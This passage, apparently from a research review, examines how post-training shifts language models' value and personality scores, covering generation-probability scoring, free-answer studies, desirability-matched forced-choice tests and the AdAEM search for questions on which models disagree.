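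Gemma3-4B's result is also the hardest to interpret. Scores cannot exceed 6, so the rise of 2.22 on benevolence means that the base model scored at most 3.78. By the same reasoning, it scored at most 3.86 on universalism. Random answers would average 3.5. The base model's ranking of values barely resembled the assistant's, and its ratings varied between values no more than chance would produce. The base model may have been unable to use the questionnaire, in which case much of the rise comes from post-training teaching it to answer.

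The rises of about one point in Gemma3-27B and Qwen3-30B are more credible, but they are smaller than the 1.25 points that greater confidence alone produced in the example above. Song and colleagues don't report how confident each model was, so these rises could come from new preferences, greater confidence or both.

The rank correlations are more informative, because a uniform gain in confidence leaves the order of the values unchanged. In three of the four pairs, the base model already ranked the values in mostly the same order as the assistant. Post-training can't have created that shared order, so the base models presumably learned it from human text. This supports the explanation that models learn which answers people approve of, at least for the ranking of values. A correlation of 0.87 still allows the order to change. For example, four of the ten values could move two places and the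 other six could move one.

### More consistent ratings for each value

Post-training also made the ratings more consistent within each value. Song and colleagues again measured this with eta-squared, the share of the variation in ratings that the values explain. The table gives eta-squared for the original Portrait Values Questionnaire items and for the versions rewritten with fewer cues. The chance level is 0.231.

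| Pair | Original items, base → post-trained | Rewritten items, base → post-trained |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.485 → 0.642 | 0.476 → 0.367 |
| Gemma3-4B | 0.194 → 0.523 | 0.457 → 0.546 |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.490 → 0.748 | 0.463 → 0.449 |
| Qwen3-30B | 0.499 → 0.540 | 0.417 → 0.425 |
| Mean | 0.417 → 0.613 | 0.453 → 0.447 |

Eta-squared rose in every pair with the original items, but its average did not change with the rewritten items. Song and colleagues conclude that post-training strengthens answers specific to each value when the value is easy to recognise.

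Greater confidence is a poor explanation for this pattern, because stretching all the scores uniformly leaves eta-squared unchanged. For example, if two benevolence items each rise from 4.75 to 6 and two power items each fall from 2.25 to 1, eta-squared is 1 both before and after. Confidence could still matter if it grew only for the items with obvious wording, but that growth would itself be a response to the cues.

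The three base models other than Gemma3-4B did not answer the original items at random. Their eta-squared on those items is about 0.49, roughly twice the chance level. The comparison for these models is therefore not open to the objection that base models answer almost at random, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found.

There are two reasons for caution. With four pairs, the test's lowest possible p-value is .0625, which is the value Song and colleagues report for the difference between original and rewritten items. The pattern also differs on the personality questionnaire, where post-training left the average eta-squared on the original items almost unchanged (0.379 before, 0.361 after), and rewriting the items roughly halved it in both base models and assistants. Base models must therefore already rely on obvious wording in personality items, so post-training can't be the only source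 of that reliance.

### Scoring models by the replies they find probable

Questionnaires measure how a model describes itself, but its users mostly care how it replies to them. Song and colleagues therefore also calculated generation-probability scores, which are based on the probability a model assigns to prewritten replies to everyday queries. This method works equally well for base models because it doesn't require them to follow instructions.

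The replies come from Value Portrait, a data set that Han and colleagues published in 2025. It contains 520 candidate replies, five for each of 104 real queries from chatbot conversations, Reddit and the advice column Dear Abby. To find out which values a reply expresses, the developers had 681 people rate how similar replies were to their own thinking and complete a short version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire. The developers tagged a reply with a value if its similarity ratings correlated at 0.30 or more with people's scores on that value.

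To score a model on value $v$, Song and colleagues take every query $s$ that has at least one reply tagged with $v$. Let $S_v$ be the set of these queries and $R_{v,s}$ the tagged replies to query $s$. The score is

$$g_v = \frac{1}{|S_v|} \sum_{s \in S_v} \frac{1}{|R_{v,s}|} \sum_{r \in R_{v,s}} \log P(r \mid s),$$

where $P(r \mid s)$ is the probability that the model would reply to $s$ with exactly the text $r$. The formula averages over the tagged replies to each query, and then over queries, so a query with several tagged replies doesn't count for more than the others.

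These scores have no ceiling in practice, because the exact wording of even a likely reply has a very low probability. A model also has no opportunity to describe itself favourably. To check that the five ready-made replies were realistic, Song and colleagues had each model write ten replies of its own to every query and ranked all 15 by probability. The highest-ranked ready-made reply typically came fourth.

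But the probability of a reply depends on much more than its values, including its length. If the geometric mean of a model's token probabilities is 0.5, a 40-token reply scores −27.7 and a 60-token reply scores −41.6. A value whose tagged replies are long would therefore score low in every model. Song and colleagues' main finding, that the two kinds of profile disagree, held up when they divided by length.

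Two further results raise doubts about how well the scores measure values. First, in a test on people whose data had not been used for the value tags, the tags explained 8.4% of the variation in similarity ratings, compared with 2.3% by chance. They explained only 2.2% of the variation in the models' probabilities, so replies that people see as expressing the same value have nothing noticeable in common for the models. This could mean that models have no stable values that shape their replies, as Song and colleagues suggest, or that the effects of length, style and subject mask any effect of values.

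The second result comes from telling the assistants to adopt a persona, such as a man, someone over 80 or a left-wing voter. Their questionnaire scores shifted roughly as the corresponding groups differ in the European Social Survey. The average cosine between these shifts and the survey differences was 0.60, where 1 means the same direction, 0 means unrelated and −1 means opposite. For generation-probability scores, the average was −0.03. Either a persona barely affects the values in a model's replies, or these scores can't detect the effect. In the second case, the scores might also miss changes from post-training.

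### What post-training does to the replies

The generation-probability scores provide no evidence that post-training makes models' replies more benevolent in general. For benevolence, universalism and agreeableness, 11 of 12 questionnaire scores rose after post-training. Of the 12 generation-probability scores for the same traits, seven rose and five fell, and the average change was zero.

Post-training did change the generation-probability profiles, though, and in similar ways for different models. Song and colleagues put each ten-value profile on a common scale and, for each pair of models, subtracted the base model's profile from the assistant's. The six cosines between different pairs' changes ranged from 0.61 to 0.97 and averaged 0.78. The questionnaire profiles changed in a different direction. Within each pair, the cosine between the questionnaire changes and the generation-probability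 changes was between −0.30 and +0.14, with an average of −0.10.

An average cosine of −0.10 indicates no relationship rather than a tendency to move in opposite directions. With only ten values, two unrelated sets of changes would typically have a cosine about 0.33 above or below zero, so all four results are within the range expected by chance.

The similarity of 0.78 is far outside that range. It could arise because post-training gives different models the same priorities, or because it gives them the same style. All the models were scored on the same 520 replies, so if post-training made blunt replies less probable, for example, every value with many blunt replies would fall in every model. The four pairs also come from only two developers, Alibaba and Google.

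The link between questionnaires and replies is weak for the value profiles themselves as well as for changes in them. Across the eight assistants Song and colleagues tested, the rank correlation between a model's questionnaire profile and its generation-probability profile averages 0.31, compared with 0.74 between two versions of the questionnaire. The correlations range from −0.08 for Qwen3-30B to 0.72 for Qwen2.5-72B, the only one clearly distinguishable from chance with ten values per profile.

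The four matched pairs don't support the theory that post-training causes this gap by teaching models to give good answers about themselves without changing how they reply. The average correlation between the value profiles from questionnaires and from replies was 0.32 in the base models and 0.34 in their post-trained versions. It rose in two pairs and fell in two. The base models' questionnaire answers were therefore no better a guide to their replies. The correlation for personality did fall, from 0.53 to 0.28, but with only five traits, a few changes in rank are enough to cause that.

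### Free answers in the STONIC study

Chetvergov and colleagues found an even weaker link between models' questionnaire answers and the values they expressed when writing their own replies. The models read 5,144 situations, including everyday dilemmas and conflicts over the use of AI, and wrote what should be done and why. A program then identified which values each reply supported or opposed. For the 14 models with usable results on the 40-item Portrait Values Questionnaire, the median rank correlation between the two value profiles was 0.04.

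Power ranks last and benevolence ranks near the top in the average profiles from both the questionnaire and the free answers. But universalism drops from second on the questionnaire to ninth in the free answers, while conformity rises from ninth to third. This is probably partly because the situations bring up some values more than others. For example, security ranks first in the answers about AI, and conformity ranks first in those about everyday dilemmas.

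The scoring program adds a good deal of noise. It detected no values in 47% of the free answers. Compared with three people's labels for 200 of the answers, the program distinguished present values from absent ones only slightly better than chance, scoring 0.585 where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Chetvergov and colleagues point out that it was built for a somewhat different task. Such noise tends to pull correlations toward zero, so 0.04 probably understates the true relationship.

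The models were more consistent when they rated replies to a situation and then chose between replies to the same situation, with a median correlation of 0.73 between the two value profiles. The weak relationship therefore doesn't mean that models answer inconsistently in every format.

The study also compares base models with post-trained versions in 13 families. For free answers, the median change was close to zero for every value, and benevolence rose in only four families. This seems to contradict the questionnaire results of Song and colleagues, but absolute scores can hide a change in priorities. Chetvergov and colleagues list the top two values in each model's free answers, and 12 of the 13 families have a list for both versions. The table shows how often each value appears in the top two.

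| Value | Base models with it in their top two | Post-trained models with it in their top two |
|---|---|---|
| Achievement | 9 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Benevolence | 2 of 12 | 9 of 12 |
| Security | 9 of 12 | 10 of 12 |

Benevolence moved up the ranking mainly because achievement scores fell while benevolence scores stayed about the same. Post-training therefore seems to have raised the relative priority of benevolence in what the models wrote. But the margins are often tiny, and a different scoring program might have ranked the values differently. The study also accepted any text that wasn't empty, so the base models may have written something other than an answer, such as a continuation of the story.

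### Whether post-training hides differences

To show that differences between models have shrunk, a researcher needs to compare the spread of benevolence scores among base models from different families with the spread among their post-trained versions. A rise in every assistant's score would not prove that post-training hides differences, since scores that all rise by the same amount and stay below the ceiling remain as far apart as before.

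Noise has to come out of both spreads first. Let $s$ be the standard deviation of the scores across models, and $e$ the typical standard error of one model's score when the wording of the prompt varies. The variance that is left for real differences is

$$\hat{\sigma}_B^2 = s^2 - e^2 .$$

Correcting for measurement error can change the conclusion. Suppose benevolence scores have a standard deviation of 0.70 among base models and 0.30 among assistants, and the assistants' standard error is 0.10. The assistants' corrected spread is 0.28. If the base models' standard error is 0.30, their corrected spread is 0.63, and post-training has more than halved the differences between models. If the base models' standard error is 0.65, their corrected spread is 0.26, and the differences haven't shrunk. Base models are probably the noisier group, since many of them can barely use a rating scale.

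Changes in confidence can widen or narrow the gap between models' scores even when their preferences stay the same. Suppose one base model puts half its probability on 6, another puts half on 4, and both spread the rest evenly over the whole scale. They score 4.75 and 3.75. If post-training makes both certain of their favoured answers, they score 6 and 4, and the gap doubles. If two base models instead both favour 6, but put 30% and 80% of their probability on it, they score 4.25 and 5.50, and the gap disappears once both are certain. The spread of scores across models should therefore be calculated after bringing all the models to a similar level of certainty.

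Neither Song and colleagues nor Chetvergov and colleagues report such a comparison of spreads. Song and colleagues publish only the changes between base and post-trained scores under the shared protocol. Subtracting these changes from the assistants' scores in the main test wouldn't give the base models' scores, because the main test used written answers, and its results for Qwen3-30B differ considerably from those under the shared protocol.

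Across the four pairs, the changes in benevolence scores have a standard deviation of 0.91. The standard deviation of a difference can't exceed the sum of the standard deviations of the two scores, so those of the base models and their post-trained versions must add up to at least 0.91. At least one of them is therefore 0.45 or more. This means the models can't have had nearly identical scores both before and after post-training, but the figures don't show which group varied more.

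STONIC lists the top two values in each model's free answers, which allows a rough comparison. Among the 12 base models, the most common pair is achievement and security, which six models share. Among their post-trained versions, it is benevolence and security, which seven share. Each group contains five different pairs. By this measure, post-training changed which values ranked highest but left the models about as alike as before. The comparison leaves out eight of the ten values and the size of every score, and it does not cover the questionnaire.

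Moral foundations data on matched pairs would be a useful second test, but the moral foundations studies covered so far compare finished assistants or, in the case of Abdulhai and colleagues, versions of GPT-3 that may differ in other ways. Münker (2025), in *Political Bias in LLMs*, gave the first version of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire to openly available models 50 times each. The paper reports results for a "base" condition, but "base" there means that the prompt assigned no political identity, and the results include no matched pairs. Suitable data may exist elsewhere.

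In Münker's results without an assigned identity, the variance of a model's answers to the same question ranged from 0.025 for Mixtral 8x7B to 0.309 for Llama 2 70B, which correspond to standard deviations of about 0.16 and 0.56 on a scale from 0 to 5. Averaging 50 repeats makes this noise negligible, but variation between wordings would remain.

A proper test would need many more than four pairs. In a one-sided test at the 5% level that treats the two groups as independent, the standard deviation of four base models would have to be about three times that of four assistants for the difference to be significant. With 20 pairs, a ratio of about 1.5 would be enough. The pairs should come from different developers, since models from one developer may share much of their training data.

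Even a clear reduction in spread would not show whether post-training had hidden the differences between models or removed them. Researchers could test whether base models' scores help predict how their post-trained versions treat users, beyond what the post-trained versions' own scores predict. If base models' benevolence scores did so even when all the post-trained versions scored 6, that would be good evidence that the questionnaire had failed to detect a real difference.

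## Forced choices between equally desirable statements

Two assistants that rate both helping people and treating everyone equally at 6, the top of the scale, get identical scores. A researcher can ask each assistant which of the two statements describes it better. Suppose that without a ceiling one assistant would score 7.4 on benevolence and 6.4 on universalism, and the other 6.2 and 7.0. The first should choose helping and the second equality, which would reveal a difference that was not visible in the ratings.

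A forced-choice question makes the respondent choose between paired statements. If the options were helping people and being rich, every assistant would probably pick helping people, the better-looking answer. Psychologists therefore try to pair statements that look equally good, so that the respondent has to choose on some other basis.

*Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, by Li, Shi and colleagues, compared forced choice with ratings on Big Five questionnaires in six models. Okada, Furukawa and Bunji report in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs* that forced choice separated the models better in that study and that its results depended less on temperature. They argue that such tests still reward the better-looking answer unless the statements are carefully matched, and in February 2026 they published a test with much stricter matching.

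### Building the test

Okada and colleagues began with 100 statements that measure the Big Five personality traits. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rated how desirable the characteristic each statement describes is for an adult, from 1 (very undesirable) to 9 (very desirable). Each model rated every statement 30 times, in a new random order each time, and the researchers averaged the 60 ratings for each statement. The two models' average ratings correlated at 0.993. The researchers then dropped two statements about voting, leaving 98.

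Models might judge desirability differently from people, so the researchers also had both models rate 100 adjectives that people had already rated. Each model's ratings correlated with the human ratings at 0.95. This is reassuring, but the check covered single adjectives, not the statements in the test.

An optimisation program then chose 30 pairs. It first minimised the largest desirability gap within any pair, and then, without enlarging that gap, minimised the sum of the squared gaps. No statement could appear twice, and each of the ten combinations of two different traits had to appear three times, so each trait appears 12 times. The largest gap in the finished test is 0.18 points on the nine-point scale, and the average is 0.03. The table shows five of the pairs.

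| Statement | Desirability | Paired with | Desirability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respect others (agreeableness) | 9.00 | Remain calm under pressure (low neuroticism) | 9.00 |
| Am concerned about others (agreeableness) | 8.87 | Carry out my plans (conscientiousness) | 8.87 |
| Believe that others have good intentions (agreeableness) | 7.43 | Can say things beautifully (openness) | 7.62 |
| Keep in the background (low extraversion) | 4.70 | Do not like poetry (low openness) | 4.63 |
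| Cut others to pieces (low agreeableness) | 1.00 | Dislike myself (neuroticism) | 1.02 |

The desirability ratings also have a ceiling. An average of 9.00 means that both models gave the top rating all 30 times, so the scale can't show any difference in desirability between "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure". A model that has to choose between them might still find one more desirable.

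The researchers gave the model the same 60 statements in two formats. In one, the model rated how accurately each statement describes the respondent, from 1 to 7. In the other, it compared two statements at a time on a scale from 1 (the left one is much more accurate) through 4 (about the same) to 7 (the right one is much more accurate).

### Scoring the comparisons

The obvious way to score such a test is to count how often a respondent picks the statement for each trait. With 30 pairs, the five counts always add up to 30, so somebody high on all five traits gets the same total as somebody low on all five. Psychologists call these scores ipsative. An agreeableness count of 8 is above this respondent's average across the five traits, but it doesn't mean that the respondent is more agreeable than somebody with a count of 6. *It's All Relative*, a meta-analysis of 49 samples, found that traits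 correlate less with each other in forced-choice tests than in matched ratings, though the extent of the problem varied considerably.

Item response theory offers a way to put respondents on a common scale. It treats each statement as having a certain appeal to the respondent, equal to the respondent's trait level $\theta$ multiplied by the statement's discrimination $a$. The discrimination is negative for statements that describe the low end of a trait. The answer depends on the difference between the appeal of the right statement ($R$) and that of the left one ($L$):

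$$P(Y \ge k) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\eta - \kappa_k)}}, \qquad \eta = \frac{a_R\theta_R - a_L\theta_L}{\sqrt{2}} .$$

Here $Y$ is the answer from 1 to 7, and $\kappa_k$ is the threshold for answering $k$ or higher. Suppose both discriminations are 1, and the respondent's level is 1.5 on the right-hand statement's trait and 0.5 on the left-hand statement's trait. Then $\eta$ is about 0.71. If the threshold for 5, the mildest preference for the right-hand statement, is 0.5, the respondent has a 55% chance of answering 5 or higher.

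A program estimates the trait levels, discriminations and thresholds together from all the answers, which takes a lot of data. Okada and colleagues had 900 completed questionnaires for each format, from nine models, 50 personas and two instructions.

### Honest answers and best impressions

The 50 personas had trait levels drawn at random, with correlations between traits like those in people. The model received a short description of how strongly the persona had each trait, using words such as "extremely" or "a bit", and an instruction to answer as that person. There were nine models, three each from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5.

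Each persona answered both formats twice. One instruction asked for honest answers, and the other asked the respondent to make a really good impression. For each trait, the researchers subtracted the honest score from the best-impression score, and divided the mean of these changes by their standard deviation:

$$d_z = \frac{\text{mean change across personas}}{\text{standard deviation of the changes}} .$$

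They reversed the sign for neuroticism, so that a positive shift always means a more desirable score. The denominator, which is the standard deviation of the changes, has a large effect on the result. If scores rise by 0.5 on average and the standard deviation is 1, the shift is 0.5. If the average rise is the same but every persona rises by nearly the same amount, so that the standard deviation is only 0.25, the shift is 2.0.

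With ordinary ratings, all nine models shifted in the desirable direction on all five traits, and the shifts were consistently large. The matched pairs reduced the average shift for every model, often to nearly zero, and the reduction was greatest in the models that had shifted most on the ratings. Okada and colleagues call a shift of up to 0.2 negligible and advise against using a format that produces a shift above 0.5. Most models shifted by more than 0.5 with ratings and typically by less than 0.5 with pairs. Some still shifted noticeably with pairs, and larger models were not reliably better than smaller ones.

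People also distort ratings more than forced choices. Speer, Wegmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Comparing Forced-Choice and Single-Stimulus Personality Scores on a Level Playing Field*, combined studies that used matched versions of both formats. When people faked, scores rose by 0.75 standard deviations on ratings and 0.41 on forced choice. For traits that are especially desirable in the setting, they rose by 0.99 and 0.61. Cao and Drasgow (2019), in *Does Forcing Reduce Faking?*, found an average rise of only 0.06 on forced-choice tests when the stakes were high, so the human benchmark depends a good deal on which studies are included.

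Okada and colleagues describe the models' shifts on ratings as comparable to those of people told to fake, but warn that the human studies differ in their tests and scoring. The units may differ too. Human studies usually divide the shift by the spread of scores between people, not by the spread of the changes. If honest and faked scores have equal spread and correlate at 0.7, a human shift of 0.75 becomes 0.97 in the unit used for the models, and a shift of 0.41 becomes 0.53.

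Models that chose at random would also get the same scores under both instructions, so a lack of distortion doesn't show that a test measures anything. The researchers therefore correlated the honest scores with the trait levels they had assigned to the personas. Ratings usually matched these levels better than pairs did. With pairs, most models still had correlations of at least 0.50, which the researchers consider acceptable; they consider 0.70 strong. The comparison is a little unfair to pairs, because 60 statements produce 60 ratings but only 30 choices.

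### The overall level that matched pairs miss

Item response theory can compare respondents' overall trait levels only if the pairs give information about those levels. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2024) explain in *Mix-Keying or Desirability-Matching in the Construction of Forced-Choice Measures?* that a pair gives little such information if both statements describe the high end of their traits, because a respondent high on both traits and one low on both may choose the same statement. Test designers therefore include some pairs in which one statement describes the high end of a trait and the other describes the low end of a different trait. But the statements in such a pair are usually not equally desirable.

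Okada and colleagues required 40% to 60% of their pairs to be mixed in this way. Their published list has 12 mixed pairs out of 30, and all 12 involve neuroticism, the only one of the five traits whose low end is desirable. For example, the pair "Respect others" and "Remain calm under pressure" counts as mixed because the first statement describes high agreeableness and the second describes low neuroticism. If the trait were called emotional stability, both statements would describe a high end. The same is true of the other 11 pairs, so renaming the trait would leave none of the 30 mixed, without changing how much information the answers contain.

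The small shifts are good evidence that a persona's relative strengths persist under the instruction to impress, but much weaker evidence that the test can measure how agreeable, calm and conscientious the persona is overall. If a persona that wants to make a good impression presents itself as one standard deviation better on every trait, both statements in a desirable pair become more appealing, and both statements in an undesirable pair become less appealing. When the statements have similar discriminations, the difference in appeal within each pair hardly changes, and neither do the answers.

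The recovery results don't settle this either. A test could measure perfectly how far each trait lies from a persona's own average over the five traits, yet give no information about that average. Given the correlations used to draw the personas, its scores would still correlate with the true trait levels at about 0.74, which is above the researchers' threshold for strong recovery.

Losing the overall level may be acceptable for Schwartz's values, since researchers usually remove it by centring. *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems* (2026) uses 366,120 forced choices from eight models to derive each model's hierarchy of values, which doesn't depend on the overall level either. The loss is more serious for moral foundations, where researchers often want to know whether one model endorses loyalty more strongly than another, not just whether it ranks loyalty higher.

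### Testing an assistant without a persona

Personas leave room for scores to rise above the honest answers. A persona described as extremely disorganised should rate itself low on conscientiousness when honest, and can rate itself much higher when told to impress. An assistant with no persona may already be at the maximum. If it rates all four benevolence items 6 when asked to be honest, it will presumably do the same when asked to make the best impression.

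The mean change is then zero, but an assistant that flatters itself under every instruction would give the same answers as one that accurately reports a kind character. A researcher who takes this to mean that the answers contain no distortion could therefore be wrong. The standardised shift is undefined, because the standard deviation of the changes is also zero.

An assistant that scores just below the ceiling can produce the opposite error, where a small change looks large once it is standardised. With no personas to average over, the researcher would have to average over different wordings of the prompt, which might all produce nearly the same change. If benevolence rises from 5.9 to 6.0 and the changes have a standard deviation of 0.05, the standardised shift is 2.0, which looks enormous. Publishing the raw change and the honest score next to the standardised shift would make both errors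 visible.

The honest condition may not be a neutral baseline, even when its scores are below the ceiling. Its prompt told the model that it was about to complete a personality questionnaire, and in earlier work a similar label was enough to make GPT-4's answers more socially desirable. If the honest answers are already inflated, the difference between answers under the two instructions measures only the additional inflation.

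Giving a default assistant pairs of statements instead of rating scales avoids the ceiling, but the assistant could answer "about the same" every time. Removing that option forces a choice, which might depend on the statements' positions. Okada and colleagues randomized which statement appeared on the left. With a single assistant, presenting every pair in both orders would be better. If the assistant picks the left statement both times, its answers show a preference for the left position and can't be used to infer its values.

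### Pairing the Portrait Values items

A matched version of the Portrait Values Questionnaire would begin with ratings of how desirable each item is, either for a person or for an assistant. Okada and colleagues asked what is desirable for an adult, which suits personas, but an assistant may apply a different standard to itself. Seeking adventure, for example, might look attractive in a person and odd in an assistant, so a pair matched for people could still have an obvious answer for a model. Raters could judge each item by both standards, and the researcher could keep only the pairs that match on both.

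Value questionnaires have few items to pair. Okada and colleagues used 12 statements per trait, whereas the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire has only two or three items per value. If each item could appear only once, the test would have ten pairs, too few to cover the 45 possible combinations of values. Models don't get tired, though, so a researcher can reuse the items. The 21 items form 198 pairs that combine two different values, or 396 prompts with both orders. The researcher could run all the prompts and score only the pairs whose items match on desirability.

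Benevolence and universalism are probably the most useful values to pair. Both sound desirable, both reach the ceiling in some assistants, and choosing between them is informative because it means weighing the people one is close to against people in general. Self-direction might also match some of these items in desirability. Achievement, stimulation and hedonism could be compared with each other if raters find them about equally attractive.

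Scoring would require discriminations and thresholds for 198 pairs, and a few dozen assistants are far too few respondents to estimate them. A researcher could estimate them from people or from models playing personas and then apply them to the default assistants, assuming the statements work the same way for both groups. Without that assumption, the researcher can still compare how often each assistant prefers benevolence to universalism in matched pairs.

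Ranking many items at once is an alternative to comparing them in pairs. In a Q-sort, the respondent sorts statements into a fixed number of places from lowest to highest, so the statements can't all go at the top. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (2026) uses this format with items for Schwartz's values. The fixed places prevent a ceiling effect, but some statements can still be more socially desirable than others, and a model can rank those highest.

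### Benevolence and power

The contrast between helping others and controlling them may matter most to people worried about how assistants behave, but it is the hardest to test with matched pairs. Models already agree on it. In a comparison of 31 models from seven developers, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *What do the AIs think of us?* (2026), every model put universalism first and power last.

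Pairing the original items without matching them for desirability could make socially desirable answering worse. Li and colleagues gave people a questionnaire on six traits in four forced-choice versions and as ordinary ratings. When people tried to look good, their scores rose by 0.25 standard deviations in the version with the strictest matching and 0.70 in the version with the loosest, compared with 0.47 on the ratings. Putting an attractive statement next to an unattractive one can make the difference between them more obvious than reading each alone. Also, if all assistants choose helping over being rich, the researcher learns as little from the pair as from a rating item that everyone scores 6.

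Strict matching has a drawback too, because it can make scores less predictive. In the same study, scores from the most strictly matched version explained on average 11.7% of the variation in outcomes such as education, wages and conduct at work, compared with 16.7% for the loosest version and 18.1% for the ratings. The ratings' advantage came from outcomes that people had also reported on rating scales and disappeared for more objective ones such as wages.

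Benevolence and power could also be linked through other values, without ever being paired directly. Suppose raters give the benevolence items a desirability of about 8.5 and the power items about 3.5. A third value could connect them if some of its items were rated near 8.5 and others near 3.5. The Big Five statements allow this because they describe both ends of each trait. Those for agreeableness range from "Cut others to pieces" at 1.00 to "Respect others" at 9.00. The Portrait Values items, however, all describe somebody who holds the value, so the items for one value are likely to be much closer together in desirability. Forced-choice tests of the Dark Triad (narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy), such as the one in *Can Forced-Choice Response Format Reduce Faking of Socially Aversive Personality Traits?*, can pair one unattractive trait with another, but power has no obvious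 partner of that kind among Schwartz's ten values.

Researchers could write new items that describe the absence of a value. "They don't mind whether other people obey them" might look about as good as a statement about helping a friend, but this pair can't measure the difference between benevolence and power. Suppose one assistant has a benevolence level of 2 and a power level of −2, and another has levels of 1 and −1. If the two statements discriminate equally strongly, each has an appeal of 2 for the first assistant and 1 for the second. Both assistants should then answer "about the same", although the gap between benevolence and power is twice as large in the first. Matching the statements removes the influence of desirability, but it also removes most of the information about a contrast that runs in the same direction as desirability.

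The remaining option is to rewrite the items so that power looks better or benevolence looks worse. A power item could describe somebody who takes charge when a group can't decide, and a benevolence item somebody who covers up a friend's mistake at work. These statements might be about equally desirable, but they also involve responsibility and honesty, and an assistant could choose between them on those grounds. Researchers would have to give people the new items along with the original questionnaire, and keep only those that still correlate with the value they are meant to measure. Researchers could instead use scenarios that ask for a choice between two options and include details that make both defensible.

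## Questions chosen because models disagree on them

Pairing equally desirable statements changes how a model answers but largely preserves the questionnaire's subject matter. A researcher can also change the subject matter. If every assistant agrees that society should promote fairness, the researcher can instead ask whether employers should let people overwork for higher pay. One assistant might defend free choice while another puts health first.

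*AdAEM* (Duan, Yi and colleagues, 2025), which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, presents an automated search for questions on which models disagree. They argue that existing value tests capture only what models share, because the questions are too general or because models have already seen them in training. Post-training has aligned most assistants with widely accepted values, so another high score on those values doesn't help anyone choose between models. Their claim about existing tests fits care and fairness fairly well, but loyalty and purity scores on the ordinary questionnaire already differ widely between assistants.

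### How the search works

Duan and colleagues start with 1,535 general questions on social issues, based on topics from existing data sets. Four fairly cheap models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral 7B and DeepSeek-V2.5) help revise the questions. A panel of nine models then answers the revised versions to show how much disagreement each one causes. The panel consists of the same four plus GPT-4-Turbo, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Mistral Large, GLM-4 and Llama 3.3 70B. It mixes American, Chinese and European models because the researchers expect models from different cultures to disagree more.

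The aim is to find the question $x$ that maximises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{K} \left\{ \alpha_i\,\mathrm{KL}\big[p_i(v \mid x)\,\|\,p_M(v \mid x)\big] + \frac{\beta}{2}\sum_v \big|\hat{p}(v \mid x) - p_i(v \mid x)\big| \right\}.$$

Here $p_i$ is the mix of Schwartz's ten values that model $i$ expresses in its answers, $p_M$ is the average mix over the $K$ models, and $\hat{p}$ is the mix of values in the question itself. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one mix is from another. The weights $\alpha_i$ and $\beta$ are hyperparameters.

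The KL part rewards disagreement. With two equally weighted models, it is 0 if both appeal only to universalism, and it reaches its maximum of ln 2 (about 0.69) if one appeals only to universalism and the other only to self-direction. The part with $\hat{p}$ rewards answers that go beyond the values in the question, since almost any model will talk about equality if the question is worded in its favor.

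The probabilities used in this formula aren't available for closed models, so Duan and colleagues replace them with simpler scores. For each pair of models, they divide the number of values that either model expresses by the number that both express. They add a score for how differently the models word their opinions and another for the range of values within each model's opinions.

Two details of the printed formulas look wrong. The ratio for pairs of models divides by zero when the models share no value, which is probably a misprint. More seriously, the total score subtracts the term for expressing values beyond those in the question, although the objective adds it. If the program also subtracts it, it favours questions whose values the models repeat.

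### One question through the loop

One published question is whether limits on campaign finance can reduce the influence of private wealth on politics, compared with unlimited contributions in the US. The steps below follow the published procedure, but the starting question and the answers are hypothetical.

1. The starting question is "Should politics be fair to everyone?" All nine models appeal to universalism and security. Each pair expresses two values and shares both, so the ratio is 1, the lowest possible.
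2. The program chooses a topic to work on. It favours topics that have produced high scores so far, with a bonus for those it has rarely tried. The bonus keeps it from spending its whole budget of 1,500 rounds on a few early successes.
3. A language model writes three new questions on the chosen topic. One of them is about limits on campaign finance.
4. The four cheap models answer it. The program keeps answers that clearly express a value and differ from what the other models say. A language model then suggests improvements and rewrites the question to bring out those differences. It has to produce a single yes-or-no question, without adding background or making it longer. The program can repeat this step several times.
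5. The panel of nine answers the revised question. One model appeals to universalism and security, and another to self-direction, achievement and security. Together they express four values and share one, so their ratio is 4.
6. The high score makes the program more likely to return to this topic. The highest-scoring questions go into the finished test.

The ratio rises with the variety of values expressed as well as with disagreement. Two models that express one value each, with nothing in common, get a ratio of 2, while the pair above gets 4 despite sharing a value. The search therefore favours questions that prompt many kinds of reasons. The finished test has 12,310 questions.

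### From reasons to value scores

In the test, a model gives its three main reasons for each answer. A classifier labels the values in each reason, and a value counts as expressed if at least one reason appeals to it, whether the model supports or opposes the proposal. For example, if one model supported campaign limits for the sake of equality and another opposed them for the same reason, both would count as expressing universalism. The scores therefore measure which values come up in a model's arguments, which may not match what it would do.

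Duan and colleagues turn these labels into scores with TrueSkill, a rating system for competitions with many players. On each question, the models that express a value beat those that don't. A model's final score for that value is its average chance of beating the other models, on a scale from 0 to 100.

Win rates magnify small differences near the ceiling. Suppose one model expresses benevolence on 95% of questions and another, independently, on 90%. Among the questions where only one of them does, it is the first model about 68% of the time, so a simple head-to-head count turns a five-point difference into a score of 68 to 32. This is useful if the difference is real, but part of the separation then comes from the scoring rather than the new questions. Win rates also don't measure absolute levels, so models in a group would each score 50 on benevolence whether they were all equally ruthless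 or all equally kind.

To check that the scores respond to values, the researchers instructed o3-mini to reflect one value at a time. On average, its score for the chosen value rose from 76 to 99, and its scores for opposing values fell from 76 to 41. The test can therefore detect a strong, deliberate shift, but it also has a ceiling. Without any instruction, o3-mini already scored 99.6 on stimulation and 98.4 on tradition. Its tradition score fell to 95.1 when the instruction named tradition.

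o3-mini's high scores on both stimulation and tradition are odd, because Schwartz's theory treats these values as opposed. The model's reasons probably touch on more values than those of other models, which would explain both scores. Win rates for each value must average 50 across the ranked models, but o3-mini averaged 76 across all ten values. Centring each model's scores on its own average would remove much of this general tendency.

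### Comparisons with static tests

Duan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo, Mistral Large, Llama 3.3 70B and GLM-4 their new questions and three static tests. On a 57-item Schwartz survey, the four models had very similar profiles. On ValueBench, a collection of psychological questionnaires, scores differed between values but not between models. Scores on ValueDCG, which tests how well models understand values, barely differed. On the new questions, the four models' profiles differed visibly.

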